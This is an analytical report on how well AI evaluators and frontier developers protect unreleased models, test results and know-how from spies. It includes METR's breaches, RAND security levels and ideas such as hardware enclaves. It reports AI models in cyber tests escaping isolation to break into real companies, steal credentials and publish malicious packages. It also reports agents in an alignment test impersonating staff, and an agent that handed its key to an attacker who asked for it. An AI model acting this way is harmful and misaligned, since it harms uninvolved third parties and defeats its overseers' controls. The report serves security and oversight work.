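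The government is still working on its plans for the next incident. In October the Cabinet Office said AISI and the NCSC were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The Cabinet Office was also considering how organisations should report near misses. An evaluator that reported near misses would help others fix the same faults, but it would have to leave out details that might help an attacker.

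### The American centre

Far less is public about security at CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Even the size of its staff is unclear. Its budget is only about $10 million a year, so it must depend heavily on its parent, NIST, and on specialists from other agencies. After the centre expanded its voluntary agreements with developers in 2026, the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the centre would use in its tests, let alone how it would protect the models.

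The institute's main known advantage is that its agreements allow testing in classified environments. A classified network can be cut off from the public internet so that a hacker abroad can't log in with a stolen password. But testers on such a network can't query the developer's ordinary servers, so someone has to install the model on machines inside it. Classified testing may therefore give the government a copy of the model's weights, which most evaluators never have.

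Classified systems can also have flaws, like those Mythos found in its authorised test. An isolated network still makes theft much harder, but a patient state could look for an insider, or for a supplier whose equipment goes into the building.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act covers the centre's ordinary systems. The law requires each federal agency to run a security programme that follows NIST's standards and to have an inspector general or outside auditor evaluate it every year. Classified systems have separate and generally stricter rules. NIST's staff wrote the standards and should understand them, but that doesn't guarantee that every part of the Commerce Department applies them well.

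The annual evaluations also have limits. The bank regulator earned the second-highest rating while hackers were apparently reading its email. The victims of the 2023 email theft by hackers linked to China included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary. The theft came before the testing centre existed, but it shows that Chinese intelligence has already taken an interest in the centre's parent department.

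### The EU AI Office

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including evaluators, to protect the confidential information they obtain, such as trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need. They must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

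The duty to delete could significantly reduce what an intruder can find. A similar rule might have left much less to find in CISA's chemical security tool. Confidentiality duties alone protect less, since no legal duty could have stopped the hackers who breached the European Medicines Agency from using an employee's account.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of a scientific panel set up under the Act, to do some of the AI Office's testing. The experts must be skilled, diligent and independent of AI developers, but the criteria don't include a security clearance or a secure place to work. Panel members do have to keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission could add requirements to the experts' contracts.

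The security of a European test may depend on the university or company where the expert works. A researcher's laptop could be an easier target than the Commission's network. The Commission could avoid much of this risk by requiring experts to work on its own systems, which CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, supports.

### Smaller national institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and note that Britain often helped set them up. The number comes from a government announcement of an agreement to form an international network, so some institutes may be much further along than others. An institute made up of a few researchers inside an existing laboratory would inherit that laboratory's security, whether strong or weak. There is little public information about how any of the institutes protects unreleased models or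 test results.

Several of these institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, as do private evaluators, including some in the US. Small institutes that use it don't have to build and secure their own. But its shared use also gives state hackers a reason to look for flaws in Inspect or try to insert malicious code, because the same attack might work against many evaluators. Anyone can read the code, which should make tampering easier to spot, but an institute with only a few engineers may install updates without reviewing them.

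The institutes also share what they learn. AISI says it informs allied governments about new capabilities and risks, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions its work with CAISSI. If AISI sends a sensitive finding to five governments, a spy can look for it in six places, and AISI's defences protect only one of them. The risk depends on what the institutes exchange. A general warning about hacking skills would be much less useful to a spy than a working method of defeating a model's safeguards.

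### Whether being part of a government helps

Access to intelligence services is probably the biggest advantage. The NCSC tracks hostile states and can warn an institute about a campaign before any security company publishes findings on it. Sims, in the magazine Security Matters, quoted AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, on a "deepening partnership with the national security community". AISI also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), which criticised AI's growing role in defence.

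These partnerships also make the institute a better target. The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators can draw on national security knowledge that others lack. An institute that uses secret information about weapons or hacking to design its tests has to protect both that information and the developer's. The extra protection may outweigh the extra risk if the institute does the work on a classified network, but probably not if it uses an ordinary office network.

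Vetting helps mostly against insiders, such as North Koreans who apply for jobs under stolen identities. It doesn't stop hackers from taking over a legitimate user's account, and the hackers at the medicines agency and the US bank regulator used accounts that already had access.

Pay is a harder problem for governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has attracted leading technical staff despite offering less than private companies. It may find security engineers harder to attract than researchers. Researchers get early access to models that few others can study, while guarding a network is much the same job at a bank that pays twice as much. The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security roles in the British government was vacant or held by a temporary worker in 2023–24. AISI recruits from the same market, though it might be doing much better than that.

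AISI's political visibility could make it a target even for states with no use for its technical work. The institute is now close to the prime minister, whose AI Taskforce leads much of the government's work on AI. The US government has also treated access to AISI as a political matter, by asking developers to withhold new models from it. A foreign government might break into AISI's email to learn about British policy or relations with the US, and find test results there too. It might also steal a report and publish it to embarrass the prime minister.

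## Security at private and non-profit evaluators

Private evaluators can't count on an intelligence agency to warn them of an attack. Outside hackers attacked METR, a non-profit evaluator, twice in the spring of 2026. Neither attack looks like the work of a state, but they are still the best public evidence of how well a small evaluator can defend itself, because METR has described both the attacks and its defences in unusual detail.

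### METR's defences on paper

METR had about 30 staff and no separate security team when it was audited in 2025, according to its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025). METR (2026) explained in February how it protects developers' secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Only the researchers testing a model can see its replies. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interrogations.

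METR staff log in with FIDO2, a standard that ties each sign-in to the genuine website. This should defeat fake sign-in pages like the one Chinese hackers sent to AI policy experts. Most of METR's services also accept logins only from approved devices. These measures address careless talk, stolen passwords and, to some extent, disloyal staff. METR did not say whether the measures would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

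The audit, a SOC 2 Type I, offers limited reassurance. The auditors judged whether METR had designed suitable controls as of 1 August 2025. They did not test whether the controls worked over time, which would take a Type II audit. They examined the main platform METR runs its evaluations on, but not the sandboxes its programmers use.

### The attacks on METR

The March 2026 attack began on a machine that the auditors would never have looked at. METR (2026) disclosed in August that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud. The researcher had used AI to write the web app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login check, so anyone on the internet could use it for several days. An attacker found the app and obtained an agent's key for querying AI models by asking the agent for it.

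The thief used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests consume huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it. The developer offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Three weeks is long enough for a large distillation campaign. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, $600,000 would buy 30 billion tokens, enough for 15 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. That is nearly as many exchanges as in the campaigns Anthropic blamed on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. METR did not say what the thief did with the key, which worked only for public models. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage.

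In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried lists of stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff.

During the same period, a bug in the website where METR publishes test transcripts would have let outsiders read unpublished results in a database. METR had also mistakenly put some outputs from sensitive models in that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

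METR's own classification of its data shows how close the attackers came to something valuable:

| Type of data, from least to most sensitive | Examples | Exposure in the two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Public transcripts and results | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models, keys to those models | An attacker stole one key |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of unreleased models, hidden chains of thought, keys to safeguards-off models | Some outputs were accessible, with no sign of theft |
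| Highly sensitive information | Training methods, release dates, developers' internal incidents | None known |

METR learned about both the hacking campaign and the bug from outsiders, much as the US bank regulator relied on a warning from Microsoft. State hackers might well have left fewer clues than these hackers did. METR responded by shutting down nearly all its public services and blocking its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

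### What Apollo Research discloses

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has published much less about its defences. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and starts every project at its highest level of secrecy. In November 2025 it was working towards a SOC 2 Type II audit and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The statement gives no figures for Apollo's staff or security spending.

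An older, undated policy from Apollo Research covers developers' confidential material in more detail. Apollo aimed to hide developers' names from its own researchers, who would see only "model 1". It was also willing to examine a model's internals in a supervised room at the developer's premises, on machines with no outside connection. A spy who broke into Apollo would then find much less, but Apollo did not say that any developer had accepted the offer. It declined to discuss its information security in public, which is a reasonable precaution but leaves outsiders unable to judge whether Apollo could resist a state or even a competent criminal.

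Apollo also appears to have advertised for someone to build its security programme, according to a listing on the job site Talanto. This person would lead the certification work, be the main security contact for AI developers and manage office IT. That is a lot for one person, though small organisations often combine these jobs.

### Irregular's test networks

Irregular, the cybersecurity evaluator, has more money, having raised $80 million in September 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* put its annual revenue in the millions of dollars. Its size is uncertain, since the company directory TrueUp lists 30 employees and another, Startupim, lists 125. Irregular also knows the theft of AI models well, having written a paper on it with the research organisation RAND (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

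Irregular builds simulated company networks and asks AI models to break into them to find a hidden piece of information. In 2026, some of the networks were found to have internet access that they should not have had. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, so the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed.

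On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an isolated test. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations, which Anthropic had not detected before. The earliest cases dated from April.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude broke into that company's systems, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. In the last run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

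Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI, whose models had also exploited a real website that they mistook for the target (OpenAI, 2026). Meta disclosed that one of its models had also breached a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

The oversight failures were fairly ordinary. Anthropic said that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, could have revealed the problem sooner. It accepted that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the evaluator's difficulties. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours for a set of evaluations that may involve thousands of simulations, and ordinary security software is little help in spotting a problem because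 it flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test.

Irregular did not say in its post how many incidents there were or when they happened. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record contrasted the post with AISI's report on its own July incident, which included numbers and times. Irregular also traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents each involved a different scenario.

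These incidents don't show that a foreign hacker could have broken into Irregular, because the models started inside the test networks and attacked outwards. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of customer systems or a leak of customer data, and Anthropic said the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

The incidents show weak monitoring. Between April and July, models repeatedly reached the internet from tests that should have been isolated from it, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed. An intruder already inside one of those networks might have used the same connection to send out transcripts. The theft would have been hard to spot because the models being tested were supposed to behave like hackers.

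### The Trajectory Labs tests

A similar problem affected another evaluator in October 2026. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports three events involving Trajectory Labs in which AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. Epoch said the agents had not accessed any private data.

This happened during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The agents may therefore have had no instruction to hack anything, unlike the models in Irregular's exercises. The events came about two months after the disclosures about Irregular, which evidently did not stop agents in other evaluators' tests from acting against outsiders. The events are little evidence of whether a hacker could get into Trajectory Labs, since the agents were again attacking someone else.

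### One evaluator, several developers

One mistake at Irregular affected three competing developers because all three used the firm. CyberScoop noted that its tests included unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described Irregular as a startup trusted by the top AI labs, and Startupim also lists Google DeepMind and government agencies among its clients.

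OpenAI said that the related incidents at other developers came from the same testing environment. Those incidents involved models getting out, but a similar fault that gave a spy access might have exposed several companies' unreleased models at once. The damage would depend on how well Irregular keeps its clients' tests and credentials separate, which its post does not explain.

METR, a small non-profit, could end up with detailed records of how models from several developers slipped out of control. It investigated the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic was then discussing a METR review of its own three incidents, with access to all the transcripts, and AISI also wanted METR to examine its July incident. Such records would interest a spy who wanted to know how the best American models attack real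 systems.

Concentration also has advantages. Irregular could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic because it worked for both. If each developer had used a different evaluator with the same fault, the others might have taken much longer to find it. An evaluator with several paying clients can also spread the cost of a security team across them.

### Limited access and limited control

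Evaluators can reasonably argue that they don't need a developer's defences, because they have much less to protect. Many see only a model's outputs, and for only a few days. METR's audit report lists short retention periods among the ways METR has protected collaborators' data. A hacker who broke in a few months after a test might find an expired key and few documents. This protection works only if evaluators delete or separate old material, and METR's misplaced transcripts show how easily material can end up in the wrong database.

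Evaluators also don't control all of their own security. The developer decides whether a test model has its safeguards on, how much of the model an evaluator can see and what limits apply to the evaluator's key. A spending cap might have ended the theft from METR within days. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how test systems are isolated, credentials are handled and incidents are reported. Developers can write stricter requirements into their contracts, but a small evaluator may struggle to meet them without more money.

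METR's independence makes security harder to fund. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, although it used about $400,000 of free credits (METR, 2026). When METR works without a fee, it has to find other funds to protect the developer's secrets. Apollo generally charges developers the market rate, so it can include the cost of security in its fees.

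## How evaluators' security compares with developers'

Developers publish little about their defences, and evaluators publish even less. Most public information is about how well companies protect their model weights, which evaluators seldom hold. The closest thing to a common measure is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND (2024) proposed for AI developers.

### RAND's five levels

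RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts hacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, and estimates which class could carry out each of 38 ways to steal weights. It draws on interviews with security officials, industry specialists and staff of AI companies. Each class has a matching security level, which a system reaches if it can probably stop attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND expects |
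|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware security keys, qualified staff always available, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two independent layers of defence, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four independent layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
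| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers, weights stored on a completely isolated network |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters for espionage because a state doesn't put its best people on every target. SL4 covers standard operations, which each institution in that class can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Stealing an evaluator's report would probably be a standard operation, whereas stealing the weights of the best American model might well be a top priority.

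In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top security level on its scale, impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of a standard for that level, so people are still working out what it requires. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

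The scale doesn't fit evaluators well. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. Know-how is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can pick some of it up by photographing a page of a report, glancing at a screen or having a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore sets out a separate five-level scale for know-how, with 44 routes of attack. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards are more like this know-how than like weights.

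### What developers say they can withstand

Twelve companies have published frontier safety policies that cover information security, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it can't stop. In its February 2026 risk report, it said its security programme protected the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. It said stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

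This puts Anthropic at roughly SL3 against outsiders and perhaps a little lower against its own staff, since RAND's SL3 requires protection against disgruntled employees. The controls are still fairly strict. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, and only approved software runs on staff devices. The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The most sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even those made with valid credentials.

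Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for all frontier developers, including protection against their own chief executives. However, the security goals in Anthropic's own roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, do not specify a RAND level. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but it had given physical security less attention.

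The clearest outside accounts of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's security are from 2025 and may be out of date. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review from that August, noted that Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI had not yet written its standard. Only Anthropic said it wanted to keep states out, and the reviewer doubted it would manage this in time. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) lists OpenAI's measures as including layered defences and "zero trust", under which its systems are supposed to check every request, even one from inside the network.

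*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of its own security. But outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The speaker in *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on protecting data centres and weights, gave an estimate but first noted that the labs' actual levels are not public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, but none of its 37 indicators grades security specifically. It also criticised the frameworks for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits.

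Most likely, leading developers can stop most criminals but can't rely on stopping a determined state. No evaluator seems to have published a RAND security level for itself. This includes Irregular, even though its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Leaks at the developers

Developers have also had security failures. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. RAND considers this kind of know-how the hardest to contain.

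In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group got in on the day Anthropic launched the model's limited release. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence the incident went beyond the vendor's systems.

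The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covers a risk report Anthropic published in August, probably describes the same incident, since the model, the month and the involvement of contractors all match. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key, which they used to query models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no filters to block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip, much as METR did when hackers were probing its systems in May.

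The Next Web also reports a much larger exposure at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people on its feedback platforms, where contractors test and rate replies, could use its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with a vendor. A later search of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. It is unclear how many of the 50,000 could reach unreleased models, so their access may have been less valuable than an evaluator's. But no known evaluator has given nearly that many people access to a model with its filters off.

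None of these incidents involved the theft of weights. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in full after the company gave them to outside researchers, and RAND says a 2024 leak of a model from the French developer Mistral is arguably a second case. No frontier developer seems to have confirmed that a state stole its weights. This is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

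### Staff, spending and access

The figures that would settle which side is better defended are mostly missing.

| Organisation | Security staff | Security spending | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | About 50,000 on feedback platforms until April 2026; number with access to weights unknown |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
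| AI Security Institute (AISI) | A team of unknown size | Unknown share of £66 million a year | Unknown; more than 100 technical staff |
| US government's testing centre | Unknown | Unknown share of about $10 million a year | Unknown; staff from other agencies may take part |
| METR | A security lead, with a full-time engineer planned | Unknown | Unknown; about 30 staff in 2025 |
| Apollo Research | Unknown; apparently advertised for someone to build its programme | Unknown | Unknown |
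| Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 30 or 125 staff, depending on the directory |

The developers almost certainly have more security staff and larger budgets, since they are far bigger companies with much more to lose. A rough comparison with RAND's list also suggests that evaluators' security is weaker. METR uses login keys of the kind RAND expects at SL2. But RAND also expects qualified security staff to be constantly available at that level, which METR, with about 30 people and no separate security team, would have struggled to provide in 2025. RAND places defence against state hackers two levels higher, at SL4.

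Small size also has an advantage. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to use them to the low tens, which was about the size of METR's entire staff. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

### What each extra holder adds

Suppose a developer writes a confidential paper about a model and gives it to four evaluators. Suppose also that each of the five organisations has a 5% chance of suffering a breach in any year, independently of the others. Each then has a 95% chance of getting through the year safely, and the chance that all five do is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

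1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23,

or about 23%. If the developer had kept the paper to itself, the chance would have been 5%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them, but the example separates the number of holders from the quality of their security. On average, four out of five breaches would happen at evaluators, even though every evaluator in the example is at least as secure as the developer. If most leaks did turn out to come from evaluators, that alone wouldn't prove they were careless.

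The result depends heavily on how secure the evaluators are. If each had a 1% chance of a breach and the developer still had 5%, the chance of at least one breach would be about 9%. That would rise to 38% if each evaluator had a 10% chance. The risk also grows with time. If all five organisations kept the paper for three years at the original 5% a year, the chance of at least one breach would reach 54%, compared with 14% for the developer alone.

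Real breaches are not independent. If all five organisations used the same flawed software, and any attack breached either all of them or none, the chance of a breach would fall back to 5%. But a spy who failed at the developer might try harder at the evaluators, which would raise their risk. And hackers who get into an organisation don't necessarily find the paper.

Actual documents may have fewer outside holders than in the example. When Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), it showed them to METR, an internal review team and its technical employees more broadly. With METR as the only outside holder, the example's invented 5% gives a yearly risk of about 10%. Anthropic said it also planned to show some external reviewers the passages it had removed from its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, so the number of holders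 may be growing.

The calculation doesn't apply to weights that only the developer holds. Four evaluators who query a model over the internet have no copies of it for anyone to steal. They would add to the risk of weight theft only if a thief could use something they hold, such as a paper on the developer's security, to break into the developer's systems.

### The case that evaluators are the weak link

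Small evaluators have to protect some of the same secrets as their clients with far less money. To meet RAND's SL3 benchmark, a developer has to make sure that its suppliers' security is consistent with its own. An evaluator still hiring its first security engineer probably wouldn't meet that standard. RAND also warns that otherwise comprehensive protection fails if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere, and the same is true of a confidential paper.

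An evaluator that works for several developers also pools their secrets, which makes a break-in more rewarding even if it is no easier.

Shallow access is only partly reassuring. Hurel and colleagues point out that seemingly low-risk access can still help an attacker do something more serious. A spy who read an ordinary evaluator's email, for instance, would learn whom to impersonate at the developer and what a normal request from that person looks like.

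### The case that they are not

Most evaluators have so little access that breaking into one would be a poor substitute for breaking into the developer. The developer has the weights, the code, the training records, the people who understand them and, in most cases, a copy of whatever the evaluator reported.

Developers also offer spies many more ways in. Anthropic gives every full-time employee the unredacted version of its safety roadmap, which includes security details it withholds from the public. It has also relied on contractors whom other companies vetted. In 2024, hackers emailed people at OpenAI, and they are the only group known to have targeted a frontier developer's staff for their AI work. Spies may have ignored evaluators because developers were accessible enough, though attacks on evaluators may also have gone unnoticed.

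Some evaluators have government support. AISI can call on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the American centre can test models on classified networks. This support is valuable but does not guarantee security. RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security include several American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

A developer's headcount is the less convincing half of this argument. Anthropic's 50,000 feedback workers could talk to models, but there is no sign that they could read its internal documents on training or security. A large workforce makes it easier to plant or recruit someone, but that person still needs access to the secrets, which is probably easier to get at a 30-person evaluator.

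### Which secrets are easier to steal from whom

Model weights can normally be stolen only from the developer. The main exception would be a copy installed on a government's classified network. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the US requires for its most sensitive intelligence, so a copy in a top-secret facility could be better guarded than the original. A copy on a university's or small company's machines would be a much better target.

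Training methods, too, are probably easier to steal from the developer than from an evaluator. Many of the developer's employees know parts of the methods and discuss them every day, as the reported theft from OpenAI's messaging system suggests, while most evaluators never learn the details. The comparison is different for an evaluator with deep access, which may have a single document describing what a spy inside the developer would have to piece together.

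**Use of an unreleased or unfiltered model.** The evidence doesn't show whether evaluators or developers are better at preventing this. The key a thief stole from METR worked only for public models, while the key contractors obtained from Anthropic's side worked for Mythos Preview. Evaluators are more likely to have versions without cyber safeguards, because some of their tests require them.

Evaluators, at least the small private ones, probably protect findings and methods of defeating safeguards less well than developers do. Evaluators write the reports, so their drafts, transcripts and failed attempts may contain more than the developer receives. Intelligence agencies help to defend government institutes, so it is less clear whether those are weaker than developers.

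**Private test questions and comparisons between developers.** Only the evaluator has these, so a spy who wants them has no alternative target.

### How far the drug regulator is a fair comparison

The obvious precedent is the breach of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), but most AI evaluators have less to lose. A company that wants to sell a medicine in Europe must by law give the regulator a full dossier, including how it makes the product, and the regulator keeps it. Most AI evaluators never receive the equivalent. They send questions to a model on the developer's servers.

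A developer can also give a government institute less information, or none, whereas a drug company must describe its manufacturing process to its regulator. A hacked evaluator would therefore have only what developers had chosen to share. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception, as it can request access to source code and may eventually hold files much more like a medicines dossier.

The comparison with the EMA works better for what an examiner writes itself. The intruders there also took internal emails, which helped make the later leak so awkward for the agency. AI evaluators write similar material even if they have no copy of the model. They argue about whether a result is real, record which attacks worked and draft reports that they may never publish.

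In both fields, the company also depends on the examiner to notice when documents are stolen. An AI developer can at least watch for unusual use of its model, which gives it some warning of stolen keys.

The difference between evaluators who hold a developer's confidential documents and those who only have access to its model may shrink as evaluators become auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks and relies on querying the model and on limited private information. An audit at the second level takes months. The auditors interview staff and read unredacted safety cases, which are a developer's full arguments that its model is safe. They also see records of management decisions, samples of training logs and information about past incidents.

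Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. It is not yet clear how thorough the audits will be or where the auditors will keep their files. An auditor who kept copies of everything on the second level's list would hold files that a foreign intelligence service might want as much as it wanted the EMA's.

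## Ways to limit what an evaluator can lose, and the cost to testing

The surest way to limit what hackers can steal from an evaluator is to keep the material somewhere else. Evaluators can test a model on the developer's servers, at the developer's offices, in a classified government facility or inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a chip where outsiders can test a model without being able to copy it. All four mainly protect the model. An evaluator's written findings, which are probably the secrets that small evaluators guard least well, need ordinary precautions such as deleting old files. Most of these measures also make testing slower or less thorough.

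### Remote access to the developer's servers

The evaluator usually queries the model on the developer's machines, so the weights never leave the developer. The developer cancels the evaluator's access key when the test ends.

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 this way before its release. It had access for 10 business days and could see the model's reasoning. But these tests only supplemented its main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities, and an interview with an employee. A hacker who broke into METR a month later would probably have found an access key that no longer worked, but might still have found the scores and interview notes.

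Remote access can also go deeper than prompts and replies, through the controlled interfaces that Charnock and colleagues call "structured access". *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls the deepest version "de facto white-box" access. It lets an evaluator run any process on the model without copying its parameters. To fine-tune a model, for example, the evaluator could send training examples to the developer, whose servers would train the model and keep the altered version. The evaluator would only send questions to that version.

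A stolen key is more dangerous under this arrangement, because the thief can retrain the model too. The developer could approve each request by hand, but it would then see exactly what the evaluator was looking for.

### Testing on the developer's premises

An evaluator can instead send its staff to the developer. The staff pass a background check, work under escort on the developer's machines, read confidential papers in a review room, and leave with only the notes the developer has agreed to release. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and screening. US bank examiners work inside the largest banks, and Apollo Research has offered to examine models in a supervised room at a developer's offices.

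On-site evaluation protects documents as well as weights, since the evaluator has no copies to lose, but it doesn't protect what the visitors remember or write in their report. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called it "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". It is demanding for the developer, which has to provide rooms, machines and escorts during the busy weeks before a release.

The evaluator's private test questions are also more exposed, because they run on machines that the developer controls and a dishonest developer could copy them. A government institute would be even less willing to bring questions based on secret information about weapons.

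On-site testing is also only as secure as the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). But the developer already has the weights and papers, so keeping everything there at least avoids giving attackers another target.

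### Classified government facilities

A classified facility is the obvious choice for tests that use state secrets. Staff with security clearances run the tests on an isolated network, and the prompts, replies and findings stay there unless an official approves their release.

The drawback of testing a model in a classified facility is that it usually requires a second copy of the weights. The American testing centre can test models in such facilities, but no public account seems to list the ones it has tested there.

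Secrecy also makes the results less useful. The developer's engineers may need clearance to read the details of a flaw they have to fix, and outside researchers can't check the evaluator's work. Most private evaluators would also need clearances to take part.

### Hardware enclaves

In a hardware enclave, neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. A test might go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights and the evaluator encrypts its test questions.
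2. Both load their encrypted files onto a machine whose chip has a protected area. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read the memory in that area.
3. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program inside the enclave, a step called attestation.
4. Each side checks that this is the program it agreed to, and only then releases its decryption key to the enclave.
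5. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

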